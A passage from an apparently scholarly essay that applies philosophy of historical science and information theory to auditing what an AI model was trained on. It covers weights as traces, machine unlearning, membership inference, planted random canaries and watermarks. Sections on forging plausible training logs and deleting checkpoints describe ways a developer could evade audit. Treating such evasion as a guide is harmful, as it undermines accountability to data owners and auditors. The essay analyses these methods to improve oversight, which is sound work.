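In 1984 another team reported that quartz grains from the same layer had cross-hatched fractures that only enormous pressure can produce. Geologists knew of such grains from meteor craters and the sites of nuclear explosions, and later fieldwork did not show that volcanoes make them. Most scientists then accepted that the impact had happened.

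The Chicxulub crater is the most famous evidence for the impact, but Cleland denies that it was pivotal. A crater alone would not have shown that the impact had worldwide effects. Failing to find a crater would not have counted for much either, because an asteroid was more likely to hit the ocean, where the movement of the sea floor would almost certainly have destroyed the crater. If an impact had an even chance of leaving a crater that geologists could find, failing to find one would only have halved the odds of the hypothesis.

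Evidence of the impact did not by itself show that it caused the extinction. The fossil record was too coarse to distinguish species that vanished within a few years from those that vanished over as much as 500,000 years, and some groups seemed to have been declining already. Palaeontologists went back to the field, and Peter Ward showed that ammonites, a group of shelled sea animals, survived up to the boundary and then disappeared. Others found that the pollen of flowering plants stopped at the clay and that fern spores replaced it, as expected after a catastrophe, because ferns quickly colonise devastated ground. These findings persuaded most palaeontologists that the impact was the cause, though some doubt remains about whether it was the only one. The philosophers Patrick Forber and Eric Griffith argue that the data do not yet distinguish a single overwhelming impact from an impact combined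 with other events, such as the Indian eruptions.

The evidence that an asteroid struck is stronger than the evidence for how much of the extinction it caused. The first engineer's evidence is similarly uneven, since her log records the reward but not its effect.

The asymmetry also gives scientists a reason to doubt a claim about the past when they look for more traces and don't find them. In the 1990s a team at NASA's Johnson Space Center argued that a meteorite from Mars contained traces of ancient microbes. Their best evidence was tiny, unusually pure crystals of magnetite, which some bacteria on Earth make and which no known non-living process produced. The team called the crystals a smoking gun. Other researchers then examined the rock intensively and found nothing else that was as hard to explain without life. Cleland notes that one would expect more such traces if the microbes had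 been real, and in 2002 most scientists remained unconvinced.

### Traces that nobody can read

Lewis's claim requires only that traces exist, and Cleland acknowledges that they may be too small, too scattered or too complicated for humans to decode. Light that reflected off a dinosaur in the Cretaceous may still be travelling through space, but palaeontologists will not be able to recover it. Derek Turner argued against Cleland in a 2005 article that traces may physically determine what happened and still leave investigators unable to find out.

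Turner called the resulting situation local underdetermination, to separate it from general scepticism, such as the worry that the universe came into existence five minutes ago. Turner (2015), in *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, restates the four conditions that two hypotheses must meet:

1. They are incompatible and are genuine rivals.
2. All the evidence now available supports them equally well.
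3. As far as anyone can tell, they are about equally simple, explanatory and so on.
4. Background theories give some reason to think that no evidence that ever becomes available will favour one over the other.

Turner's paper also mentions the colour of dinosaurs' eyes, which seems to meet all four conditions. Suppose one palaeontologist thinks *Tyrannosaurus* had yellow eyes and another thinks they were brown. They cannot both be right, the fossils fit either colour, and neither hypothesis is simpler than the other. The fourth condition seems to be met because the pigment of the iris seldom survives in fossils, and eye colour also depends on how light scatters in the iris.

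Cleland replies that Turner confuses degraded information with destroyed information. Better instruments can make degraded traces readable. Geologists found the buried Chicxulub crater by measuring small variations in gravity from the air. Palaeontologists inferred that one *Tyrannosaurus* was female because the inside of its leg bone resembled the bones of female birds. Cleland concludes that scientists can never rule out finding a smoking gun for a hypothesis about the past.

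The possibility that undiscovered traces survive is a good reason to keep looking, but it does little to put historical claims on an equal footing with experimental ones. Evidence that may be found later does not make a hypothesis more probable now. Two palaeontologists who disagree about a tyrannosaur's eyes should both remain uncertain, however many undiscovered traces there may be.

### The colours of the dinosaurs

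Turner's best-known example turned out to be wrong. In 2005 and again in 2007, he predicted that scientists would probably never determine the colours of the dinosaurs. Pigments decay, and artists had always guessed at the colours.

At about the same time, Jakob Vinther, a graduate student at Yale, was looking at fossil squid ink. Lius's *Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists After 15 Years* reports that he saw tiny dark balls under the microscope that were almost identical in fresh ink and in ink hundreds of millions of years old. He suspected that they were melanosomes, the small cell structures that hold the pigment melanin. In living birds, melanosomes with mostly black pigment tend to be long, and those with mostly reddish pigment tend to be round. If melanosomes could survive in fossil feathers, their shape might indicate the feathers' colour.

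In 2008 Vinther and colleagues published a test on a fossil bird feather, about a hundred million years old, with visible black and white bands. They found the structures only in the black bands. Two studies of dinosaurs followed in 2010. One concluded that *Sinosauropteryx* had chestnut or reddish-brown stripes on its tail. The other, by Vinther's team, compared 29 feather samples from *Anchiornis* with the feathers of living birds, and reconstructed a mostly grey animal with black and white wings and a reddish-brown crest.

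Some palaeontologists still dispute the method. Mary Schweitzer argued that the structures could be bacteria, which earlier researchers had reported in similar fossils. Vinther answered that bacteria should be all over the animal, not only in the pigmented parts, and that the bacteria in Schweitzer's study were much larger. Maria McNamara subjected modern feathers to high pressure and temperature to imitate fossilisation, and found that melanosomes survive but change shape. This matters a great deal if researchers infer colour from shape.

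McNamara also objects to the 62% accuracy that Vinther and colleagues reported in a 2019 study for their method of predicting feather colour. She says that scientists in other fields need 95% confidence, and asks whether palaeontologists are accepting less because they want so badly to know what dinosaurs looked like, which amounts to accusing them of applying a lower standard to a claim about the past. But the two percentages measure different things. A 95% confidence requirement limits how often a test will report an effect when there is none, whereas 62% is the share of feathers whose colour the method got right. If there were four equally common colours, a guess would be right 25% of the time, so a method that was right 62% of the time would provide modest evidence. Vinther says that the method is good at identifying black and reddish-brown but has trouble telling grey from some shades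 of blue, so the colour given for the crest of *Anchiornis* is probably more reliable than the grey given for its body.

### Betting on what nobody will know

Turner accepts that he lost his bet, though Schweitzer and McNamara might think he conceded too much. In the 2015 paper he tries to find out where he went wrong. He thinks he was right that the colours were locally underdetermined before 2008. Scientists had known about fossil feathers since 1861, but no one before Vinther had considered that their microscopic structure could reveal colour. The fourth condition requires only that background theories give some reason for pessimism, and at that time they did, though they later changed.

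Calling something unknowable is therefore partly a forecast about future science, and a scientist can have good reason to make that forecast and still be wrong. Turner thinks his real mistake was using a few examples of underdetermination to support pessimism about historical science in general, and that optimists who cite the dinosaur colours make the same mistake in reverse. There are plenty of cases on the other side. For instance, a book of dinosaur art shows a chubby *Parasaurolophus* that fits the fossils as well as the usual lean one does. An answer can also raise more detailed questions that nobody can answer, such as whether *Sinosauropteryx* hatchlings had different colours from adults. Dinosaurs probably had four types of colour receptor, where we have three, so even a perfect reconstruction for human eyes would not show how they looked to one another.

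Turner considers whether scientists should stop making such forecasts, and decides that this would be too cautious because they have to choose which questions to work on. Nobody should spend years trying to establish exactly how many tyrannosaurs were alive when the asteroid hit, for example, since so few animals of any species become fossils. But a forecast that scientists will not answer a question with their current methods, which would have been correct for dinosaur colours, is usually much safer than a forecast that no future method will answer it either.

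The distinction is useful when a developer tells an auditor that nobody can establish what caused a model's habit. If the developer means that present methods are not good enough, the auditor can ask which ones the developer tried. If the developer means that no method ever will work, the auditor should ask what physical or mathematical fact rules it out.

Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling. If all the specialists agree that a question is hopeless, nobody will develop a method for answering it. Turner calls the result manufactured underdetermination. A developer could cause this even more thoroughly than palaeontologists can, by deleting checkpoints on the assumption that nobody will learn anything from them.

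### Independent lines of evidence

Philosophers more hopeful than Turner have given several reasons for their optimism besides the asymmetry. The work on melanosomes supports Jeffares's point about generalisations, because anyone can check the relation between melanosome shape and colour in living birds. Kyle Stanford stresses that historical scientists have several ways of confirming a hypothesis, so if one fails, they may still have others.

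Forber and Griffith (2011), in *Historical Reconstruction*, argue that strong support for a historical claim consists in agreement among several independent lines of evidence. Currie, in *Hot-Blooded Gluttons*, explains that independence matters because every test relies on background assumptions, and a critic can always blame a result on one of them. If several tests rely on different assumptions and still agree, a single faulty assumption cannot account for the agreement.

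The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how large the effect is. Suppose a hypothesis starts at odds of 1:9, and two tests each give a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 9. If the tests err independently, the odds become 81:9, a probability of 90%. If both depend on the same instrument and always give the same result, the second adds no evidence, and the odds become 9:9, a probability of 50%.

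Independent methods are also valuable when they disagree, because the disagreement can reveal a mistake that researchers would otherwise have had little reason to suspect. In 2012 a team used melanosomes to infer that *Archaeopteryx*, an early relative of birds, had black wing feathers. A year later, another team used X-rays to map the chemical remains of the pigment across a whole feather and found that the feather was lighter, with black edges and a black tip. The melanosome samples had shown the colour only at particular points.

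Forber and Griffith warn that the conditions for strong support of this kind are strict, and that only some parts of the impact hypothesis meet them. Their account is closer to Cleland's than it first appears, since by 2011 she allowed that a smoking gun can be a large and varied body of evidence. But Cleland justifies the method by how many traces the past leaves behind, while Forber and Griffith argue that unrelated errors are unlikely to mislead in the same direction. Forber and Griffith's justification is safer for an unfamiliar kind of object, such as a trained model, because it requires no assumption about how many traces a typical event leaves.

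Currie adds that hypotheses about the past can support one another. Sauropods, the giant long-necked dinosaurs, grew so fast that they were probably warm-blooded. A warm-blooded animal of that size would have needed an enormous amount of food, which fits with a neck that could reach a wide area and a habit of swallowing plants without chewing. Evidence for either hypothesis makes the other more probable. Two guesses could support each other this way and both be wrong, but here each hypothesis also has its own evidence. Currie and Sterelny (2017) defend even fairly speculative stories about the past because a story can make new evidence relevant and so help decide between equally supported hypotheses.

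Historical scientists use so many methods that a single description of their work is hard to defend. Turner agreed in 2013 that much of historical geology fits Cleland's account, but argued that some important research does not involve a search for a smoking gun and that Cleland had underrated the role of prediction. Currie describes historical scientists as methodological omnivores, who use whatever will give them information. Currie and Turner write in *Introduction* that philosophers in the field have since become less interested in ranking historical science against experimental science and more interested in why particular investigations succeed or fail.

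This change makes both Cleland's claim of general equality and Turner's claim of general disadvantage harder to state. A geologist can have better evidence for the asteroid than a biologist has for a new experimental result, but worse evidence for the colour of a tyrannosaur's eyes. Claims about training will vary in the same way. An engineer with a reward log, a set of checkpoints and a retrained model may have three lines of evidence with different weaknesses, but a log and several charts made from it are only one line of evidence.

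## How much a model's weights can reveal about its training

If a developer deletes the logs and checkpoints, the finished weights may be the only trace of training left. In 1988 Elliott Sober gave an example, retold by Turner, of a trace that is easy to observe but reveals nothing about the past. A ball dropped from the rim of a bowl rolls back and forth until it comes to rest at the bottom. It would have come to rest there from any other point on the rim, so even a precise measurement of its final position doesn't reveal where it started.

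The bowl is deterministic, so determinism alone does not make the past recoverable, as Sober and Steel (2014) point out in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*. Different pasts must also lead to different presents. The past can still be recoverable when chance is involved. In one of their examples, a system that was in state 0 has a 0.96 probability of being in state 0 now, and one that was in state 1 has a 0.98 probability of being in state 1 now. Finding the system in state 0 therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 0.96/0.02, or 48, in favour of its having been in state 0 before.

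### What later steps cannot put back

Information theorists measure the worth of a trace by mutual information, which is how much one learns on average about one quantity by observing another. For quantities X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values and p stands for their probabilities. The unit is the bit, the amount one learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally probable. If X and Y are independent, their mutual information is zero.

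Suppose that D affects P and P affects E, and that D makes no difference to E except through P. The data-processing inequality then states that

I(D; E) ≤ I(D; P) and I(D; E) ≤ I(P; E)

A model's answers to an auditor's questions cannot contain more information about its training history than its finished weights do. In principle, then, an auditor who has only the answers is never better placed than one who has the weights. Even an auditor with the weights cannot recover information about the history that training has erased from them.

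The inequality allows information to stay constant. Sober and Steel also prove that it must dwindle under certain conditions. The system must have a finite number of possible states. Its next state must depend on the past only through its present state, which is called the Markov property. Finally, there must be a fixed number of steps in which the system can get from any state to any other with a probability of at least ε, where ε is some fixed number above zero. They call this last condition regularity. Then

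I(past; present) ≤ C e^(−ct)

where t is the time that has passed and C and c are positive constants. The theorem holds even if the chances of each change vary from one step to the next.

Information about the past can last forever when the conditions fail. In a population whose members have either trait A or trait B, with no mutation, one trait eventually takes over for good, so the system is not regular. Suppose that everyone now has A and that only luck decided who reproduced. Sober and Steel calculate that this outcome is i/j times as probable if the population once had i carriers of A as if it had j. In a population of 100, the likelihood ratio for 95 early carriers over 5 is 19, no matter how long ago that was.

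Natural selection changes the ratio to (1 − cⁱ)/(1 − cʲ), where c is below 1 if selection favoured A and above 1 if it opposed A. With c at 0.9, the ratio falls from 19 to about 2.4, because A would probably have taken over from either start. With c at 1.1, it rises to about 14,000. Darwin made a similar point about ancestry. Fins are so useful in water that finding them on both whales and fish is poor evidence of a common ancestor. By analogy, a model's good grammar is poor evidence about which texts it learned from, since almost any texts would have produced it. A habit that does nothing to lower the loss or raise the reward should be better evidence.

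### A fact that fades

Suppose a developer was equally likely to have used or not used a certain reward early in training. The choice leaves a trace in the weights with two possible values, and each later stage of training flips the trace with probability 0.1. After n stages, the trace is correct with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2.

| Later stages | Chance that a guess from the trace is right | Information | Likelihood ratio |
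|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 bits | 9 |
| 5 | 66% | 0.079 bits | 2.0 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.008 bits | 1.2 |

After ten stages, the trace is hardly better than a coin toss. But if the same fact left 1,000 traces, and each went through ten stages independently, a majority vote among them would be right about 99.97% of the time. Statistical tests that pool many weak traces rely on the same effect.

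Copies do not help in this way. If all 1,000 are copies of one trace made after the fifth stage, a vote can at best recover the value that trace had when it was copied, which is correct only 66% of the time.

Sober and Steel describe the biological version of this, in which an ancient ancestor may have so many living descendants that biologists can learn more about it than about a more recent one. They also report that when a trait has only two possible values and changes between them are equally probable in both directions, as in the example above, independent descendants are always at least as informative as otherwise similar descendants that share part of their lineage. With five or more possible values, those that share lineage can sometimes be more informative.

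### From flipped traces to gradient descent

The data-processing inequality applies to neural networks unchanged, but the theorem on exponential loss gives only a very weak bound for them. A computer stores each weight to a limited number of digits, so a network has a finite but enormous number of states. The probabilities of reaching all the states cannot add up to more than 1, so ε cannot exceed 1 divided by the number of states. Even a network with only 100 on-off weights has about 10³⁰ states. In the proof, the upper bound on the information falls by a fraction ε in each round of steps, which for this network is at most one part in 10³⁰. The information may actually be lost much faster, but the theorem does not establish this.

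Training probably doesn't meet the conditions, either. Developers often go through the same data several times, and each pass can renew a trace that had begun to fade. An early fact can then affect the final model through the repeated data as well as through the weights at a given checkpoint. Training steps also usually get smaller towards the end, so the weights settle in one region and stop moving among all possible states.

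Updates can also erase a difference completely or make it much larger, rather than flipping traces at random. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) construct a model with a single weight and a loss with two low points, near −2 and 2. The weight starts at 0.0001, almost exactly between them. It ends at −2 when the first of the twenty training values is −0.5, and at 2 when only that value is changed to 0.2. Because this loss has two low points, unlike Sober's bowl, the weight's final position shows which way it first moved.

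The loss function of a large network has many minima, so both kinds of history are possible in the same model. A single fact about training may also affect billions of weights, but those weights are not independent evidence of it, because the same updates adjusted all of them.

### Different data, the same weights

Weights can reveal a lot about some training histories, but they can't distinguish between histories that produce the same weights. Take a model with one weight w and the loss ½(w − x)² on an example x. The gradient on each example is w − x, and training averages the gradient over a batch, a small group of examples processed together. The batches {1, 3} and {0, 4} both give an average gradient of w − 2. If two developers start from the same weight and use the same step size, but one trains on the first batch and the other on the second, they will get identical checkpoints and the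 same final weight. If both histories are equally plausible, anyone who has only the weights and checkpoints faces local underdetermination, which in this case is proved rather than predicted.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) proves that such coincidences also occur outside toy models. Machine unlearning means trying to remove the effect of particular training data from a model, often because somebody has withdrawn permission to use it. Many researchers had judged success by whether the weights were close to those of a model trained without the data. Thudi and colleagues object that training with the data and training without it may produce the same weights.

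Their main theorem concerns training in which each update is an average over a batch. It assumes that the trainer can choose the batch size and draw any number of examples from a distribution in which no single example has positive probability. Then, for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger finite dataset whose updates can be matched at every step, to within that tolerance, by training on a second dataset that shares no examples with it. This is possible because averages over large samples from the same distribution are close to each other, as in two large opinion polls of the same population.

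The theorem proves that such datasets exist, but Thudi and colleagues note that they have not shown what the datasets look like. It applies to some larger dataset that contains the developer's, not necessarily to the one the developer used. Most importantly, both datasets come from the same source. The theorem implies that one collection of English news stories could replace another, but not that Python code could replace either. The first engineer has to choose between a reward and sailing novels as the origin of the lighthouses. These are different kinds of training history, and the theorem does not show that they would lead to the same weights.

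### Possible histories and probable ones

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) applies the idea to membership inference, the attempt to tell from a model whether a particular example was in its training data. Even when someone correctly concludes that it was, the developer may be able to reply with a training log that leaves the example out and ends in nearly the same weights. For small image models, Kong and colleagues could obtain such a log for at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They counted a log as valid if standard inference tests, run on samples of images, classified the images the same way for both models.

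They conclude that such a log raises reasonable doubt, which is enough for a court to dismiss a claim that a developer misused somebody's data. But the log shows only that another history is possible, and reasonable doubt requires one that is appreciably probable. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows that the log does little to establish that.

Suppose an author says a developer trained on her essay, and the evidence so far gives odds of 20:9 in her favour, or 69.0%. The developer then produces a training log without the essay. A developer that did not use the essay can always produce such a log, and one that did can produce it 98.8% of the time, at the success rate for the digits. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.988, the odds become 19.76:9, and the probability falls to 68.7%. At the lower success rate for the photographs, it would fall to about 66%, because a log is stronger evidence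 when a developer that used the essay is less likely to be able to produce one.

The same calculation also hurts an honest developer, whose genuine log gives an outsider no better evidence than a false one. Thudi and colleagues therefore argue that a developer can support a claim about which data it used only by following a procedure designed for outside scrutiny, and they suggest research on ways to prove that a computation ran as described. They overstate their result when they write that, where two datasets can replace each other, the logs "carry no information of what dataset was used". The mutual information between logs and dataset is zero only if the logs are equally probable whichever dataset the developer used, and one pair of interchangeable datasets does not ensure that.

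It is harder for a developer to deny training on an unusual example. Kong and colleagues prove this for logistic regression, a simple classifier, trained on one example at a time. If the disputed example lies outside a subspace that contains all the others, none of the others can produce the same update, unless the model already fits the disputed example perfectly. An auditor would then have a stronger case that a model was trained on a strange manuscript than on an ordinary news story. The researchers add that their results do not affect a developer's internal privacy tests, since the developer already knows which data it used.

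### How rare the coincidences are

The one-weight model also shows why these coincidences can exist but be rare. If we plot each pair of numbers as a point on a plane, the pairs that average exactly 2 form a line, which has no area. Two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 4 have about a 1% chance of averaging within 0.01 of 2.

Dixit and colleagues prove results of this kind for more realistic models, using measure, which extends the idea of area to any number of dimensions. They ask which examples would give the same gradient as a particular one. For linear regression and for a network with one layer, the exact matches have measure zero, as long as the original gradient is not zero. The share of near matches shrinks at least in proportion to the tolerance ε, and once ε is small it shrinks like ε^d, where d is the number of dimensions in the data. For a much wider class of models the bound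 is proportional to

ε^((d − r)/2)

where r is a number smaller than d that depends on the model's gradients. If d − r is 100, halving the tolerance divides the bound by 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. The results extend to batches. So random sampling will almost never find a match, and Dixit and colleagues infer that anybody who wanted one would need peculiar data that an auditor could recognise.

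This result is compatible with that of Thudi and colleagues because Dixit and colleagues make the tolerance smaller, whereas Thudi and colleagues fix the tolerance and make the batches larger. For example, the average of two random numbers between 0 and 4 has about a 1% chance of landing within 0.01 of 2, but the average of 100,000 such numbers has about a 99% chance. How rare the coincidences are in practice depends on batch size and on how strictly an auditor compares the updates.

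The experiments give conflicting evidence about how strict an auditor can be. Repeating a calculation on different hardware gives slightly different results, so she has to allow some tolerance. According to Dixit and colleagues, Baluta and colleagues had earlier found exact matches unrealistic because rounding errors grow during training, and Suliman and colleagues found that the errors in substituted batches are usually larger than those from harmless randomness. An auditor with a tight tolerance would then catch the substitution. But the logs that Kong and colleagues obtained drew on the other images in the same training set, and used them about as evenly as ordinary training does, so they might well have passed a test for peculiar data.

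Even if very few of the possible datasets would produce a model's final weights, the weights alone do not establish which one was used. For example, if a model's only weight is the average of two training numbers, a final weight of 2 rules out almost every pair, but infinitely many remain, and the weight gives no reason to prefer {1, 3} to {0, 4}. The rarity of a match is useful evidence when somebody has named the data in advance. If a developer deposits a dataset with an auditor before training, and the auditor later repeats the run and gets the recorded weights, coincidence is a poor explanation of the match. The match is weaker evidence if the developer names the dataset afterwards, because the developer could have chosen it to match.

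### Leaving the history out

In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) draw a more radical conclusion from Thudi and colleagues' theorem. They argue that researchers should stop defining unlearning by weights or training records, and that developers should instead guarantee something about the model's outputs, for example that the model reveals a certain person's private information at most 1% of the time. They describe the matching sequences of updates as identical, although the theorem guarantees only a match within a tolerance.

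One of their reasons is that closeness in weights can be a poor guide to behaviour. They flipped the signs of some weights in the first layer of five image classifiers, which changed the weights as a whole by no more than 2% but reduced accuracy by between 12 and 82 percentage points. This result is also a reason for caution about arguing that two training histories are interchangeable because they lead to nearly the same weights. Kong and colleagues assumed that sufficiently close models would give the same results on inference tests, but they also checked this.

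The other reason is that a model can reproduce things that were not in its training data. An image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, none of which showed SpongeBob SquarePants, still drew recognisable pictures of him when prompted. Retraining it without pictures of SpongeBob would not have prevented this, because there were none to remove. A model's picture of SpongeBob is therefore weaker evidence that he was in its training data than it seems.

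Alkhatib and colleagues consider the objection that data-protection law concerns how a company processed personal data, regardless of what its model now produces. They answer that people also want unlearning for other reasons, and that separate research should address where a model's data came from. Separating the two questions is reasonable for somebody who wants a harmful output to stop, but it does not help an auditor who wants to know whether a reward caused the lighthouses, since they could stay below 1% of a model's answers whatever had caused them.

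## Statistical tests for what a finished model was trained on

For an outsider, testing whether a model was trained on a particular text is easier than reconstructing its whole training history. An author may suspect that a developer trained a model on her essay. She cannot see the training data, but she may be able to measure the model's loss on each token (a word or piece of a word) in the essay. Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, so an unusually low loss is a sign that her essay was among them. This is the usual reasoning in membership inference.

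A model can have a low loss on a text it never trained on, because some texts, such as an ordinary pancake recipe, are easy to predict. Many methods therefore compare the model's loss on a text with that of a reference model that never trained on it.

### A comparison that outsiders cannot make

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that membership inference cannot give convincing evidence about a large commercial model, however good the methods become. Their argument concerns the false positive rate. They imagine that the developer has collected a dataset containing the essay x and flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. The null hypothesis is that the developer removed it and trained the model f on the remaining data, D₀. A test computes a statistic T(f, x), such as the loss, and reports that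 the essay was in the training data if the statistic falls within a chosen range S. Then

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], for a random model f from Train(D₀)

Train(D₀) stands for all the models that training on D₀ might produce, since the starting weights and the order of the data vary by chance. To estimate the rate, someone would have to train many models without the essay and count how many trigger the test. If 3 out of 300 did, the rate would be about 1%. Researchers can do this with small models of their own, but the author can't do it because she doesn't know what else is in the dataset or how the developer trained the model. Even if she knew, she couldn't afford to train one such model.

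The engineer who blamed the reward had the same problem with her figure of 3%. Suppose a test detects 60% of the texts that were in the training data, but nobody knows whether its false positive rate is 1% or 30%. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of either 60 or 2. If the author starts with odds of 1:9 that the text was in the training data, the probability rises to 87% in the first case and 18% in the second. The low loss is evidence in both cases, but she can't tell a judge how strong it is.

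### Three substitutes

The most common way around the problem is to run the test on texts that the developer cannot have used, such as articles published after the data were collected, and to treat the share wrongly flagged as the false positive rate. This estimate averages one model's results over many texts, but the false positive rate for a text is defined as an average over many models that never trained on it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, models that never trained on the essay have a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 otherwise, while their loss on every later article is always 1. A test that reports membership when the loss is below 0.5 has a false positive rate of 50% for this essay, but the estimate from the later articles would be 0%.

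Later articles also mention later events. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports that Das and colleagues showed that simple classifiers could beat the published methods on several standard collections of texts. The classifiers had no access to the model and had only learned to tell old texts from new ones. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters with OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data are public. The researchers matched texts from the training data with outside texts of similar vocabulary and, where they could, similar quality and date. When comparing one text of each kind, the best of 18 methods gave the training text the higher score 68% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, this percentage changed by as much as 42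 points for some methods, so a badly chosen comparison can have a larger effect than the training itself.

A second substitute is to choose "debiased" texts that are hard to tell apart. Meeus and colleagues compared papers posted on arXiv in the month before the training data of the model OpenLLaMA ended with papers from the month after. Simple classifiers could not separate the two groups. But this works only for texts from around the cutoff date, and the stated date may be wrong. If the developer copied arXiv a year earlier, neither group was in the training data, and the test will find nothing even though the model did train on older arXiv papers.

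Maini and colleagues suggested a third comparison, between a published article and its unpublished drafts. A final version is usually more polished than its drafts, so a model might assign it a higher probability even without having trained on it. Zhang and colleagues think a more serious problem is that publication affects other text in the training data. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, and that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model will still assign the published text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because it trained on encyclopaedia articles, reviews and fan sites about Harry Potter. To estimate the false positive rate properly, somebody would have to rewrite all this related text for each alternative name and train the model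 again.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found a related weakness in tests on images. A test with a low false positive rate over a whole dataset could have a rate up to several thousand times higher on images that closely resembled a training image. They compare this with studies of firearm matching, in which examiners' false positive rate was 0.02% when the right gun was always among the options and 1.5% when it might not be. Some recent methods estimate a separate null distribution for each text. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026), for example, approximates this distribution with a bell curve, so the false positive rate is correct only if the bell curve matches the true distribution.

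### What one exposure leaves behind

Banaei and colleagues came close to making the comparison that Zhang and colleagues say outsiders cannot make. They sorted documents into 7,814 pairs of similar source, length and difficulty. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, and inserted one document chosen at random from each pair. Their comparison model was the one released by the Allen Institute for AI, which had trained on the same data in the same order except for the insertions.

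For 4,832 of the pairs, the researchers checked that both documents were new to the model and inserted one of them into the training data once. The inserted document gained more in probability than its partner in 85% of these pairs, so a single exposure clearly affects the model. However, at a false positive rate of 1%, the basic test identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3.8, which would raise the author's odds from 1:9 to 3.8:9, or a probability of about 30%. A refined statistic raised the detection rate to 8.8%. The researchers got these figures using a far better reference model than the author could ever obtain.

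The experiment also measured something like the Harry Potter effect. Papers from arXiv that nobody had inserted became more probable, apparently because the model had trained on so many other arXiv papers. This gain was nearly twice the additional gain from insertion.

A publisher with a large archive can detect training use more easily than the author of one essay, because weak traces can be pooled across documents. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data, at a false positive rate of 5%. With an earlier checkpoint of the model as the only reference, they would have needed 87 pairs for the same detection rate. But pooling does not remove a bias that all the documents share. When the researchers took 13 papers that nobody had inserted into the training data and compared them with posts from a question-and-answer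 site, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

### Randomising before training

The difficulty disappears if the owner of a text makes a random choice before the developer collects it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher who adds a random nine-digit number to each article. After training, the publisher measures the model's loss on every possible number, and concludes that the developer used the article if the real number is among the k numbers with the lowest loss.

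To find the false positive rate, suppose that the developer did not use the article, so that the model does not depend on which number the publisher drew. Take any one model that the developer might have produced. It puts the numbers in some order, and at most k of them can be in the first k places. Since every number was equally likely to be drawn, the chance that the publisher's number is one of those k is at most k/|X|. The same limit holds for every other model the developer might have produced, so it also holds for the average over all of them:

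FPR ≤ k/|X|

If a nine-digit number ranks in the top ten, the bound is 10/10⁹, or one in a hundred million. The publisher doesn't need to train a model or know anything about the rest of the data, because the probability comes from her own random draw of the number rather than from the developer's training run. She could estimate the rank from a random sample of numbers with much less computation. But a sample of 1,000 alternatives cannot by itself support a false positive rate much below one in a thousand.

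The proof requires that the number be drawn uniformly at random and that the draw affect nothing else in the training data. If another website copies the article with its number, the model may have learned the number there. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest hiding a random string in the web page's code, where only web crawlers are likely to read it. Like a developer's dataset, the number is better evidence if the publisher deposits it with a third party before training. If the publisher tests a thousand articles and reports only the best result, the bound rises to one in a hundred thousand.

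Even with a low false positive rate, the test can miss a developer who did use the article. The developer may remove hidden text, and a model may not retain a number that appeared only once in its training data.

### Watermarks and extraction

A watermark applies the random choice throughout a text. The owner uses a random key to divide a language model's vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then has the model write or rewrite the text with a slight preference for green tokens. A model that trains on enough of this text acquires a weak version of the preference, which the owner can detect by counting green tokens in its output. Zhang and colleagues show a passage with 28 green tokens where chance would give about 9, and put the probability of this at 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. This shows that the passage carries the watermark, but concluding that the developer used the owner's texts also requires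 assuming that nobody else published text with the same key. Detection can work when 5% of the training text has the watermark, but most publishers supply a far smaller share of a large model's data.

Verbatim extraction needs no preparation by the text's owner, who looks for a prompt that makes the model reproduce her text. If she tries |P| prompts, and |U| outputs are plausible and about equally likely beforehand, Zhang and colleagues put the false positive rate at roughly |P|/|U| or less. For a long passage, |U| is enormous, so this bound is very small. The weak point is the assumption that the outputs are equally likely, since a model asked to continue "1 2 3 4" will produce "5 6 7 8" whatever it was trained on. Nobody can measure |U| either.

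Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, replace this assumption with a comparison. An earlier method counted a text as memorised if a prompt shorter than the text could make the model produce it, and a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky passed this test. Cooper and colleagues showed that, with the same model, a remark a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training, also passed. They then gave the largest OLMo 2 model 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and 5,000 later ones, and checked whether it continued them word for word. For continuations of 10 tokens, it succeeded with 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary predictability. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the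 single false positive behind the second figure came from text that was in fact in the training data.

The comparison gives each suspected text a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the null hypothesis is true. If N comparison texts are available and r of them score at least as high as the suspected one, then

p = (1 + r)/(N + 1)

This is the same ranking argument as for the planted number, except that the training texts were not chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues therefore have to assume that the comparison texts are otherwise like the suspected one, and their Wikipedia passages are later-dated texts of the kind that Zhang and colleagues reject. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on how well the comparison texts match the suspected one.

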